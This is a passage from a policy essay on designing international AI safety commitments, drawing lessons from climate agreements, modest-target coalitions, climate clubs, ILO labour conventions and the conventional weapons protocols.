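Commitments can grow in this way only if the cost of keeping them falls, which may not happen in AI as it did in renewable energy. The quick tests that Karnofsky described are easier than the task they stand in for. If a model fails a set of biology questions, it probably can't replace an expert adviser. If it passes, the lab has learned much less and may need a slower and more expensive test. The cost of testing could therefore rise as models improve, even if each kind of test gets cheaper. Karnofsky also expected any given AI capability to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them would follow the same practices.

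Other people must also be able to see progress. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a lab tried hard to find a dangerous capability than to check the price of a solar panel. If-then commitments can make this worse. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's own argument that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome precautions or even a pause. If a lab with such a policy reports no change in risk level, the model could be safe, or the lab could have avoided admitting that it isn't.

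Finally, there must be time for enough rounds. In the six-party model with falling costs, self-interested effort takes eight cost reductions to get close to 6, the joint optimum of the first round. That would take eight years if costs fell by a fifth every year, or forty if they fell by a fifth every five years, the interval between Paris pledges. In either case, the joint optimum would by then have risen to almost 36.

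Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to turn voluntary practices into safety rules, and that other industries have learned from disasters. After a dam collapsed in Austin, Pennsylvania, in 1911 and killed 78 people, the state passed its first dam safety law. But a serious enough AI accident might leave no chance to revise the rules. Karnofsky likewise warned in 2024 that if-then commitments might not be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if those arrived within a few years.

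## The case for a common minimum and reciprocal promises

In both accounts so far, a party may promise as little as it likes. The third position would require members to accept a common minimum of obligations but let them choose freely above it, much as the ILO declared in 1998 that every member must respect certain basic rights at work whatever it had ratified. Members' promises would also depend on one another, so if one party held back, the others would do less in return.

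### Six parties and a modest target

In the six-party model, a coalition that does what is best for its members jointly cannot keep more than three members. Suppose each member instead promises half the jointly best effort, which is half a unit for every party in the coalition. If all six join, each contributes 3 units, total effort is 18, and each party gets a payoff of 13.5, compared with 18 under full cooperation and 5.5 with no agreement.

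A party that leaves drops its effort to 1, and the other five, now a smaller coalition, cut theirs to 2.5. The leaver saves 4 in costs but loses 4.5 in benefits and ends up with 13.0, so it does better to stay. If the other five kept their effort at 3, the leaver would get 15.5 and would do better to leave. The low target reduces the temptation to leave, but leaving is unprofitable only because the others cut their effort in response.

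*Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) showed that modest targets can attract enough extra members to achieve more than ambitious ones. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) had already calculated how far the target must fall to keep four, five or six members together, using payoffs equivalent to those of the six-party model.

| Share of the joint best that members promise | Largest stable coalition | Effort per member | Total effort | Combined payoff of all six |
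|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 57 |
| 79% | 4 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 67 |
| 65% | 5 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 77 |
| 56% | 6 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 87 |
| 50% | 6 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 81 |

Each member does roughly the same amount in every row, and the total rises because more parties join. Once everyone has joined, lowering the target further only wastes effort.

The approach also raises total effort in large groups, but leaves it far below the level under full cooperation. A hundred parties could each promise about 3.7 units of effort before anyone wanted to leave. Their total effort would be about 370, compared with 106 when only three cooperate and 10,000 under full cooperation.

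A harsher threat, such as returning to an effort of 1, would support a deeper promise but is harder to believe. After one party has left, returning to 1 would make each of the five remaining parties worse off by 6 compared with staying at 3, while cutting to 2.5 would make each worse off by only about 1.1. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, compared such harsh threats to a doomsday device because they "punish the punishers".

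Carrying out even the mild threat would be against the five parties' interests, because they would do best to raise their effort to 5, the joint optimum for five members. For this reason, Spycher and Winkler (2020), in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements*, object that members have no reason of their own to stick to a modest target. They design a market in emission permits that would give members such a reason. A formula fixed in advance might also help, since the cut would then happen unless the five agreed to stop it.

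Spycher and Winkler found another weakness. Once a country has joined, it can gain by appointing officials who care more about the environment than it does, because the agreement then gives more weight to the damage it suffers and the other members cut their emissions more. If every member does this, the agreement again requires deep cuts and only a few countries stay. The result is much better if countries appoint their officials first and let them decide whether to join.

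### "I will if you will"

*How to design climate negotiations* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) proposes that every country's promise depend on the others', under the slogan "I will if you will". *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a game. Ten players have $10 each and pledge part of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally, so players get back only 20 cents of each dollar they put in. If players simply pay what they pledged, a selfish player pledges nothing.

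The referee then changes one rule so that everybody pays the amount of the lowest pledge. Pledging $10 is now safe, because if somebody else pledges nothing, nobody pays. If everyone pledges $10, each player ends up with $20, so even selfish players pledge everything.

This rule would also produce full cooperation among the six parties. Each would like the lowest pledge to be 6 and would risk nothing by pledging 6 itself. But the referee also makes everyone contribute and lets nobody opt out. If parties could stay out, each would again prefer to be the outsider, because the rule settles how much members promise without giving them a reason to join.

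It also lets the most reluctant player set everyone's contribution. For climate policy, MacKay and colleagues therefore suggested that willing countries set a carbon price by a large majority vote, with payments to poorer countries that rise with the price. Each country would keep its own revenue and choose its own method, such as a tax or tradable permits. A single price also makes efforts easier to compare. At Kyoto in 1997, negotiators considered at least ten formulas for national emission cuts, agreed on none and asked governments to submit their own numbers.

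In the same volume, Ian Parry, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, favours a carbon price floor that countries may exceed. Some would have good reason to, since pricing carbon also reduces local air pollution and raises money. His proposal is close to the third position, which combines a fixed minimum with free choice above it.

Cramton and colleagues also qualify the claim that the main problem with self-set pledges is a lack of enforcement. If drivers chose their own speed limits, fining them for speeding would change nothing, because they would all choose the speed they already drove. Drivers accept a lower limit because it applies to other drivers too.

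Laboratory games give this view some support. Without a common commitment, players typically contribute something in the first round and less later, as they notice others holding back. Cramton and colleagues expected the Paris pledges to weaken in the same way. They acknowledge that a player who goes first can increase cooperation, but the effect is usually small. However, these games are a poor test of Hale's argument because early contributions in them do not make later ones cheaper.

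Theory is also less encouraging about matching promises, in which a country offers to cut its emissions more for every cut that others make. An earlier study had found that such promises could reduce emissions, but *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* points out that the earlier study assumed at least one country was polluting more than its own interests justified. If every country starts from its self-interested baseline, that result no longer holds.

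### Making it costly to stay out

Nordhaus designed a climate club to give countries a reason to join. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of the world economy with 15 regions.

Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price. At $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 percent tariff captured nearly all of them. In one example, the United States would lose about $8 billion a year by joining a club with no tariff but gain about $44 billion by joining one with a 4 percent tariff.

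Members have a reason to carry out this threat, because a small tariff usually benefits the country that charges it. They do not have to hurt themselves or pollute more to punish an outsider. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation. Bourany (2024) arrives at a much higher tariff of 50 percent and examines how retaliation would affect the club.

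A club can also require too much of its members. With a target carbon price of $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff did not get every country to join. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with the $100 target than with a $50 one, because most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining.

The six-party model shows why a club might settle for less than the ideal effort of 6 each. If members cut back in proportion when somebody leaves, the agreement can sustain an effort of 3 without any further penalty. An effort of 4 requires a penalty of about 1.2, 5 requires 3.8 and 6 requires 7.5. Moving from 5 to 6 therefore nearly doubles the penalty, but raises each party's payoff only from 17.5 to 18.

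The terms need not be identical for everyone. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes letting developing countries with low emissions join with a later net-zero date of 2055, and allowing lower tariffs on those that stay out. The largest emitters would get neither concession.

### What the single trade package gained and cost

World trade law moved from a menu of agreements to a package. According to the WTO, only countries that had signed a Tokyo Round agreement could bring a dispute under it. GATT members' rights against each other therefore depended on which agreements each had signed. The 1994 package put nearly all the rules under one dispute settlement system.

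Governments accepted the WTO package partly because they could not keep the old arrangement. The WTO replaced the GATT, so a country that refused the package risked losing its existing trading rights as well as missing out on the new ones. The largest economies could also withhold access to their markets, which other countries valued. Labs and governments that make AI safer cannot withhold the safety itself, because a lower risk of disaster also benefits those who did nothing to reduce it.

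The package also had drawbacks. *In the Shadow of Law or Power* found that governments opened trade rounds under rules of formal equality but closed them through bargaining based on power, in which the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda. Agreements reached this way can be lopsided and may even leave some countries worse off. Many developing countries, for example, had opposed the intellectual property rules they had to accept with the rest of the package. The next round, which began in 2001 on the same all-or-nothing principle, never produced a full agreement.

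### Punishing only broken promises

A club penalises parties that stay out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a scheme in which developers are free to refuse a safety commitment and are punished only if they make one and break it.

Two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Safe work costs a little each round, while unsafe work costs nothing and, in the main example, is 1.5 times as fast. But an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. If the chance of disaster is 60 percent, two safe developers each earn about 51 per round, and two unsafe ones each earn about 31. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one earns about 61 and leaves its rival with almost nothing, so both are tempted to work unsafely.

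Before the race, the developers can commit to working safely, but the commitment holds only if both agree. If one refuses, a rival that was willing to commit also works unsafely. The refuser then earns 31 instead of 61, even without any punishment.

A developer that commits and then cheats loses speed. In one version, its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and it falls behind the honest developer, which slows from 1 to 0.7 because punishing the cheat takes effort.

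Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. They compared voluntary commitments with a system that punished all unsafe work. With the speeds above, when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, a pair of developers does better if both work safely, but each is tempted to cut corners. In much of that range, if punishing was costly, unsafe work was less common under commitments than under general punishment. At lower risks, developers that openly refused to commit took over. In the model, this is a good outcome because their speed is worth more than the expected loss.

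That conclusion would be alarming as policy advice. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can look acceptable. If a disaster also harmed the public, safe work would be worthwhile even if the chance were much lower.

The more useful result is that commitments can work without penalties for refusing to commit, but this depends on developers being able to see and punish each other's breaches. When punishing slowed the honest developer as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more than two developers, but a promise that needs everyone's consent becomes more fragile as the group grows.

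### Proposals for an AI treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a common minimum for governments. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

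Scholefield and colleagues call this a conditional treaty, but its obligations depend on the risk a model poses, as in Karnofsky's if-then commitments, and not on whether other countries make similar promises. Governments would also have to agree on the computing threshold at which the minimum applies. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and any fixed threshold would become outdated as algorithms improve.

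The technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, proposes something closer to Nordhaus's club. Members would halt work on superintelligence and share supervised computing power for beneficial uses. They would deny outsiders advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and ban imports of outsiders' AI services. In extreme cases, members would disable or destroy the hardware of a prohibited project.

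Such a club could withhold chips from outsiders. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI processors. But members would also have to pay for monitoring outsiders, and the cost per member would be highest at the start, when the club was small.

These sanctions are much harsher than a 3 percent tariff because MIRI thinks a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's caution, whereas an outsider in the six-party model only contributes less. If MIRI is right, "I will if you will" is a dangerous rule for the most important precautions, since labs that relaxed them in response to a reckless rival would increase the risk. Withholding chips or market access would let labs put pressure on the rival without relaxing their own precautions.

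Rewards may be a better place to start. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* found that rewards do the most good when few parties cooperate, and that the best policy switches to punishment once cooperation is common. But it noted that punishment is very difficult to carry out in international agreements.

### Excuses and hidden breaches

A conditional promise can give a party a respectable reason to do less. Suppose six labs each promise to delay dangerous models only as long as all the others do. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six do is only about 53 percent. Under the half-depth formula, one departure lowers the others' effort from 3 to 2.5 instead of releasing them altogether.

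An unconditional minimum limits the damage further. *Regaining momentum for international climate policy beyond Copenhagen* considered conditional emission targets workable only if countries also had lower targets that applied whatever others did. A lab could likewise promise to test every major model regardless of what its rivals did, and to wait three months longer before release if named competitors did the same. Some AI companies have said that their precautions depend on those of rivals. Such statements are easier to abuse if the company alone judges whether the condition has been met.

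Reciprocity also fails if nobody notices a breach. In the half-depth agreement, a party that secretly drops its effort from 3 to 1 gets 15.5 if the others miss it and 13.0 if they find out and cut back. Keeping its promise would give it 13.5, so the others must detect at least 80 percent of breaches to remove the gain from cheating. If the minimum is an effort of 2, detecting 30 percent is enough.

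Poor monitoring is a reason to keep the common minimum undemanding or to build it from obligations outsiders can easily check, such as publishing test results or letting an outside team examine a model.

### Who can refuse the minimum

Even a minimum that is easy to check may keep out a party that everyone else needs. The United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, and the agreement had little power over a country that large. In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs work because the club soon grows large enough for exclusion to hurt nonmembers. An AI club without the United States or China might never reach that size, and MIRI's proposal depends on both joining early.

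Lowering the minimum until both countries accept it may be worthwhile, as the half-depth example shows, but only if the others would do less, or withhold something valuable, when either country refuses. Otherwise, a country can free ride on a modest package just as it can on an ambitious one. These two countries are also the hardest to penalise, because each can build powerful AI without the other and can retaliate against anyone who tries to stop it.

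## Do parties accept only what they already do? The record of labour conventions

When governments founded the International Labour Organization in 1919, they disagreed about whether members should be free to refuse a labour convention. Italy's delegates wanted every convention to bind members automatically, with a right of appeal. Britain's delegates wanted each convention to take effect within a year unless a national legislature rejected it. *Why do states commit to international labour standards?* (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) reports that the drafters thought both plans too intrusive and let each state decide which conventions to accept. The ILO now has 187 members and nearly 200 conventions, and its record provides a century of evidence on what governments accept when they can choose.

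### Choosing a convention, or three parts of one

Governments do not ratify most ILO conventions. For conventions adopted between 1975 and 1995, Boockmann (2001), in *The ratification of ILO conventions*, put the chance that a state would ratify a given convention within ten years at about 13 percent.

Convention 102, the ILO's *Social Security (Minimum Standards) Convention, 1952* (1952), also lets a ratifying state accept as few as three of its nine branches. At least one must be unemployment, old age, work injury, invalidity or survivors' benefits, and the others can include medical care, sickness, family and maternity benefits. For each branch, the convention specifies who must be covered and how much they must receive. A state that accepts the old-age branch, for example, can comply with a pension scheme that covers half of all employees and pays a typical retired couple 40 percent of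 the worker's previous earnings after 30 years of contributions. A poorer country can claim a temporary exception and cover only half of the employees in industrial workplaces with at least 20 workers.

This design makes it easy for governments to commit only to what they already do. A government that already runs adequate pensions, injury insurance and maternity benefits can ratify without changing anything and leave out the unemployment benefit it has never had. But a compulsory package of nine would have kept many countries out. Even now, only 30.6 percent of working-age people have comprehensive protection, according to the ILO's campaign page for the convention, *Social Security (Minimum Standards) Convention, 1952 (No. 102)*. The rules also slightly favour expanding commitments, since a state may add a branch at any time but can drop one only at ten-year intervals.

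### Duties that remain after a refusal

A government that doesn't want to ratify a convention must still put it before the competent national authority, normally parliament, within a year. Parliament can refuse indefinitely without breaking any rule. But whenever the ILO's governing body asks, the government must report what it has done about the subject and what has kept it from ratifying, according to the *Glossary* from ITCILO, the ILO's training centre.

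Governments that ratify a convention come under closer supervision, as *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma, 2025) describes. They report every three years on the conventions the ILO considers fundamental and every six years on the others. A committee of 20 jurists reads the reports, asks for more information and publishes its criticisms. Delegates at the ILO's annual conference then question some of the governments in public. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme faced considerably less scrutiny when they assessed their own progress. But the jurists depend heavily on what governments tell them, and a government can choose which unions and employers' associations to consult, or consult none.

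The ILO closed this gap in 1951 for one subject, the right to organise. Its Committee on Freedom of Association takes complaints from unions and employers about any member state, so a government cannot avoid scrutiny by refusing to ratify the relevant conventions.

None of these bodies can do much to a government that ignores them. The ILO's constitution allows members to take economic measures against a persistent violator, but the organisation first invoked that article in 2000, over forced labour in Myanmar (Chau and Kanbur 2001, *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*). The jurists' authority is also open to dispute. In 2012 employers' representatives rejected the jurists' long-held view that Convention 87, on freedom of association, implies a right to strike. *Pushback Against Supervisory Systems* (Helfer 2019) compares this episode with resistance to international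 human rights bodies. In any à la carte arrangement, supervisors who read more into an obligation than the parties thought they had accepted may deepen it, but may also make parties more careful about what they sign.

### Who ratifies

Chau and Kanbur set out a simple model of the decision to ratify. Each country has a baseline, the labour standard it would choose if there were no convention. Once a convention exists, a country that falls short of it suffers some loss, perhaps in reputation or trade, and the loss is larger if the country has ratified. Suppose the convention sets a standard of 10 and the loss from falling short is four times as large for a country that has ratified as for one that has not. Country A's baseline is 8 and Country B's is 4.

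| | Baseline | Standard if it does not ratify | Standard if it ratifies | Benefit needed to make ratifying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Country B | 4 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

Ratifying is much easier for A, so A is more likely to do it. If A ratifies and B does not, an observer will see standards of 9.0 and 5.2 and may credit the convention with the whole difference of 3.8. Ratification accounts for only 0.6 of it. Ratifying would have raised B's standard by 1.8, though B would still have been far from complying, so the countries that are easiest to recruit change least.

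Chau and Kanbur tracked whether 97 countries ratified four conventions from 1950 to 1992, on collective bargaining, forced labour, discrimination and the minimum working age. They estimated each country's chance of ratifying in a given year if it had not yet done so. With very few exceptions, income, openness to trade, education, urbanisation and political freedom made no difference, but countries with Scandinavian legal systems were more likely to ratify and those with socialist ones less likely. For collective bargaining and forced labour, a country was also more likely to ratify when more of its peers had, whether Chau and Kanbur defined peers by region, exports or level of development.

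The study argues that if ratifying didn't make the consequences of falling short any worse, ratification should look random. Since it did not look random, the study concludes that ratifying does make them worse, and that ratifying countries must have higher standards than they would otherwise have. But this works only if the benefits of ratifying are unrelated to the characteristics the study measured. A legal tradition could make ratification easier, or more attractive to diplomats, without affecting any workplace. The study is therefore better evidence on who joins than on what joining does. Its evidence on who joins fits poorly with the simplest version of the selection argument, under which we would expect rich democracies to ratify first.

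Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi tested two explanations for why governments follow their peers in ratifying labour conventions, using data on seven core conventions and 187 countries. A government might ratify because its trade competitors have done so and can no longer undercut it, or because countries it identifies with have come to treat ratification as proper behaviour. Their working paper found more support for the second explanation, while the version published in 2014, *Why do States Commit to International Labor Standards?*, reports strong evidence for both from 1948 to 2009. Similar countries may also ratify together because the same campaign reached all of them, which is hard to distinguish from influence on one another.

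The ILO's first convention, which limited the industrial working day to eight hours, shows that rivalry can stop ratification as well as spread it. India, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Romania and Bulgaria ratified within three years of its adoption in 1919, but progress then stalled. In a British parliamentary debate in 1925, speakers reported that Italy and Austria would ratify if other powers did, and that Belgium was waiting for Britain, France and Germany. Britain, whose decision mattered most, held back, partly because its employers and a powerful railway union objected. One Conservative member complained that piecemeal ratification widened the differences between countries, and said that all of them should ratify at the same time. These governments were offering conditional commitments, but they had no procedure for making them take effect together, so they waited for others to act.

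*Partisan politics and treaty ratification* (Boockmann 2006) finds that the preferences of governing parties had a very large influence on whether industrialised democracies ratified labour conventions between 1960 and 1996. This makes the effect of ratification hard to measure, since a newly elected labour party may ratify a convention and strengthen workers' rights in the same year without the ratification having caused the change in rights.

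### What changes afterwards

*The International Labor Organization and the welfare state* (Strang and Chang, 1993) found that between 1960 and 1980, welfare spending grew faster in countries that had recently ratified welfare conventions, after allowing for other national characteristics. The link was strong in rich democracies, especially those that had been spending little, but there seemed to be no link in less developed countries. If states had ratified only what they already did, spending should not have risen most among the low spenders. Ratification may not have caused the growth, however, because low spenders had the most room to grow and governments already planning to expand their welfare states had good reason to ratify.

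Later studies of core labour rights report much worse results. Peksen and Blanton (2017), in *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, studied seven core conventions from 1981 to 2011 and found that ratification was associated with less respect for workers' rights. They suggest that the conventions may undercut the rights they recognise, because a government can gain a good reputation by ratifying them while neglecting the standards at home. Qatar, for instance, had ratified five of the eight conventions then considered fundamental while its sponsorship system still tied migrant workers to their employers.

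Peksen and Blanton tried to rule out selection in two ways. They checked whether earlier working conditions predicted ratification and found no significant relationship. They also used the legal hurdles to ratifying a treaty in each country. If these hurdles affect how a country treats workers only by affecting whether it ratifies, then any difference in treatment associated with them must come from ratification. That assumption is doubtful, since a country with demanding checks on treaties may also have courts and legislatures that protect workers.

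Samwer (2018), in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, found a similar result for 132 countries by comparing each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed country characteristics. On a scale from 0 to 2, each additional core convention ratified was associated with a score 0.026 lower before 1998 and 0.036 lower afterwards. At the later rate, a country that had ratified all seven would score about a quarter of a point lower than if it had ratified none. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant in countries moving between autocracy and democracy.

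The conventions themselves are unlikely to have done this much damage. Many states ratified in a hurry after the Soviet Union collapsed, just as economic upheaval was hurting their workers, and comparing each country with itself cannot separate the effect of ratification from that of the upheaval. The score is also based on the US State Department's annual human rights reports, which have judged countries by changing standards. Samwer adjusts for this, though perhaps incompletely. The negative results are still strong evidence against the idea that ratification brings large improvements in practice, because errors would have to have masked them in study after study. *The Effect of ILO Minimum Age Conventions on Child Labor and School Attendance* (Boockmann, 2010) used different data and found that by 1990 child labour was no lower in countries that had ratified the minimum age conventions.

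Ma's study helps explain the disagreement by separating law from practice. It covers 177 states from 1985 to 2012 and scores them on 37 possible violations of the right to organise and bargain, 21 in law and 16 in practice. During that period, 23 states completed ratification of both main conventions on these rights. Ma matched each of them with states that had not ratified both but had similar economies, politics and earlier labour scores, then compared how the two groups changed.

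Labour law improved after ratification by roughly as much as if a country had stopped excluding workers in certain industries from unions, though from the fourth year onwards the difference was no longer statistically clear. Labour practices did not improve. Governments that ratified therefore mainly changed their statutes, which a jurist in Geneva can check by reading them.

By contrast, each time the freedom of association committee issued a new report on complaints from unions and employers, both law and practice improved slightly a year later. For a country with about six complaints over the period, the average, Ma estimates the total effect at around one modest reform in law and one in practice, such as ending the need for an official permit to join a union and stopping employers from hiring only workers who stay out of one.

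Matching cannot detect a government that had already decided to reform and ratified as part of the plan. The result on complaints is weaker still, because unions complain when conditions are unusually bad, and some of the later improvement may be a return to normal. The score is also based partly on the ILO's reports. Even so, the contrast is plausible, because a union can tell the committee about dismissals that a government would leave out of its own report.

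A further difficulty for all these studies is that states that never ratify may change too, as Country B does in the example when it moves from 4 to 5.2 without signing anything. In *Do international treaties have an impact only on ratifying States?*, Son (2023) tracked maternity leave in 160 countries from 1883 to 2018 and found that both ratifying and non-ratifying states made paid leave more generous shortly after the ILO adopted its maternity conventions. If the conventions caused this, comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers underestimates their effect. Alternatively, growing pressure everywhere for better maternity leave may have produced both the conventions and the national laws.

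Penalties might not have done better. Menashe, in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced*, argues that the ILO in practice relies on outsiders to enforce its standards, and trade agreements are one way to do so. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso (2025), in *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?*, examined 105 developing countries between 1995 and 2021. Binding labour clauses improved the law but did not change practice, so the gap between them grew. Ma found the same pattern for ratification without any trade penalty. Enforcement, like supervision, can apparently fail if nobody checks what happens at work.

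### A core for every member

In 1998 the ILO stopped relying entirely on ratification for its most important standards. Its Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work requires all members, because they are members, to respect and promote four principles: freedom of association and collective bargaining, and an end to forced labour, child labour and discrimination. States that have not ratified the matching conventions also have this duty, but they are not bound by the conventions' detailed rules. The ILO supports the duty mainly with reports and technical help.

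In *'Core Labour Standards' and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime* (2006, first published in 2004), the human rights lawyer Philip Alston objected that a privileged core would demote every other labour right, such as limits on working hours. He also criticised the Declaration for relying on soft promotion, and wanted the ILO to tie the principles firmly to its existing conventions, strengthen the follow-up and fund it properly. Maupain (2005), in *Revitalization Not Retreat*, replied that Alston's case lacked a clear method and that the Declaration could help protect workers everywhere.

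The ratification record gives Maupain some support. Governments were already ignoring most new conventions before 1998, as Boockmann's 13 percent figure shows, so the Declaration can hardly have started the neglect. Core conventions gained ratifications quickly. Convention 138, on the minimum working age, had 59 ratifications in its first 20 years and another 46 between 1997 and 2001, though the ILO began campaigning for the core conventions in 1995, before the Declaration. In 2020 Convention 182, on the worst forms of child labour, became the first convention ratified by every ILO member.

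The core also grew in 2022, when the annual conference added a safe and healthy working environment as a fifth principle and made two safety conventions fundamental, bringing the total number of fundamental conventions to ten. Safety was among the subjects the 1998 list had left out, so the ILO eventually answered Alston's objection on this point. The change applied to all members, including the majority that had ratified neither safety convention. A common minimum can therefore rise without each party opting in, at least when the new duty is as general as this one.

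Ratification totals still differ widely among the core conventions. At the start of 2025, all 187 members had ratified Convention 182, but just under 160 had ratified Convention 87 on freedom of association, and each of the two safety conventions had fewer than 100 ratifications. Governments are more willing to condemn child slavery than to accept obligations that strengthen unions against employers or the government itself.

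The United States has ratified only two of the ten fundamental conventions, on forced labour and the worst forms of child labour, and 14 ILO conventions in all. Membership still binds it to the five principles. Schaefer and Pletka (2021), in *International Labor Organization*, a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argue that voluntary standards, which members are free to decline, serve American interests and that the ILO should stand to lose American support if it abandons them. A minimum made of broad principles has kept a reluctant United States in the organisation, but the resulting duty is hard to enforce.

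It is unknown whether the core improved anyone's working life. Samwer found that the link between ratification and rights became slightly worse after 1998, but this does not answer the question, because the Declaration applied to every member on the same day and left no unaffected countries for comparison.

### What would settle it

The strongest support for the selection argument in the labour record is that ratification seems to change practice little. But many states appear to have changed their laws, so the record does not support the stronger claim that states accept only what they already do. People who expect commitments to grow can point to the influence of peers and the spread of core conventions, but most of that growth is in breadth. The ILO's success in setting and raising a common minimum strengthens the case for one. The record offers less support for reciprocal promises, because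 the ILO gave governments no way to ratify together when they asked for one in the 1920s.

Convention 102 could provide better evidence because it lets states choose which branches of social security to accept. When a state accepts pensions, injury insurance and maternity benefits but declines sickness pay, all four branches share the same government, economy and legal system. Researchers could compare the number of people who actually received benefits in the accepted and declined branches for ten years before ratification and ten years after. If coverage in the accepted branches was already sufficient and then grew no faster than in the others, the state chose what it was already doing. If it grew faster only after ratification, the commitment probably led the state to do more than it otherwise would have, although the government might still have accepted the branches it was planning to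 expand. Comparing countries where a ratification bill narrowly passed with those where one narrowly failed would help to rule that out, because they are likely to have had similar plans.

Such studies would need records of conduct from both before and after the promise. Ratings of how well AI companies keep their pledges seldom cover both periods.

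## Can an optional menu gain stronger rules? The record of the conventional weapons protocols

The ILO's annual conference adopts labour conventions by a two-thirds majority, so a reluctant government can refuse to ratify a convention but cannot block its adoption. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can also decline its rules, but they adopt new ones only by consensus. They added several between 1995 and 2003 and none since. In November 2026 they failed to agree even to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

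### A framework and its protocols

The convention sets out how states join and how they add protocols, but only the protocols restrict weapons, as *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains. Article 4 requires states to accept at least two protocols when they join. The participation figures below come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025.

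| Instrument | Main content | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Convention (1980) | General provisions | 128 |
| Protocol I (1980) | Bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| Protocol II (1980) | Limits landmines and booby traps | 96 |
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Limits them more strictly | 107 |
| Protocol III (1980) | Bans incendiary attacks on civilians and limits attacks near them | 117 |
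| Protocol IV (1995) | Bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness | 111 |
| Protocol V (2003) | Requires parties to deal with unexploded munitions after a war | 99 |

Governments must accept at least two protocols, but the average member has accepted more than four of the five, counting the mines protocol only in its amended form. Most members gave up little by doing so. For example, a country that has no laser programme can renounce blinding lasers without changing anything.

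The ranking partly fits a selection effect, in which states favor the protocols that demand less of them. Protocol I has the most parties and is probably the least demanding, since no army is known to have relied on undetectable fragments. Protocol V requires money and work and has the fewest parties of the five current protocols, but it is also the newest. The low number of parties to the original Protocol II is misleading, because newer members can accept the amended version instead.

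Totals also don't show which states are missing. Israel has not accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Myanmar are outside the convention, while Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed but never ratified it. There is also little sign that existing members still add protocols over time. Between July 2023 and March 2025, two states joined the convention and no protocol gained more than two parties, so the newcomers may account for all of the increase.

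Above all, the figures do not measure whether states behave differently. During the original negotiations, West Germany proposed a committee of experts to verify alleged breaches, but not all the other governments agreed. France and Italy recorded their regret, and China warned on signing that the lack of verification weakened the convention's binding force, according to United Nations treaty records. Measuring depth would require knowing which weapons each state had, or planned to buy, before it accepted a protocol.

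### Eight years of growth

Between 1995 and 2003 members adopted two new protocols, rewrote the one on mines and extended the convention to civil wars.

UNODA cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as an example of states banning a weapon before anyone used it. Several armies were developing such lasers, so the ban may have had an effect. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, not range-finders and other military lasers that may blind someone incidentally. The baseline for an early ban is especially hard to estimate because nobody can observe what armies would have bought without it.

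The amended mines protocol of 1996 banned antipersonnel mines that detectors cannot find. It also required antipersonnel mines laid outside fenced, marked and monitored areas to destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. Governments could put off some of these requirements for up to nine years. The Holy See, which wanted a total ban, joined in 1997 and called the changes "insufficient and inadequate". But China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all accepted the amended protocol, and none of them has joined a stricter mines treaty.

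In 2001 members agreed to apply the convention and its protocols to civil wars. This change is optional too, and 90 of the 128 parties have accepted it. Members adopted Protocol V in 2003.

The United States also took on more commitments over time. It joined in 1995 with the minimum of two protocols, accepted the amended mines protocol in 1999, and added the protocols on incendiary weapons, lasers and unexploded munitions in January 2009. France accepted the incendiary protocol roughly fourteen years after joining, about as long as the United States took. Defenders of free choice would predict this pattern.

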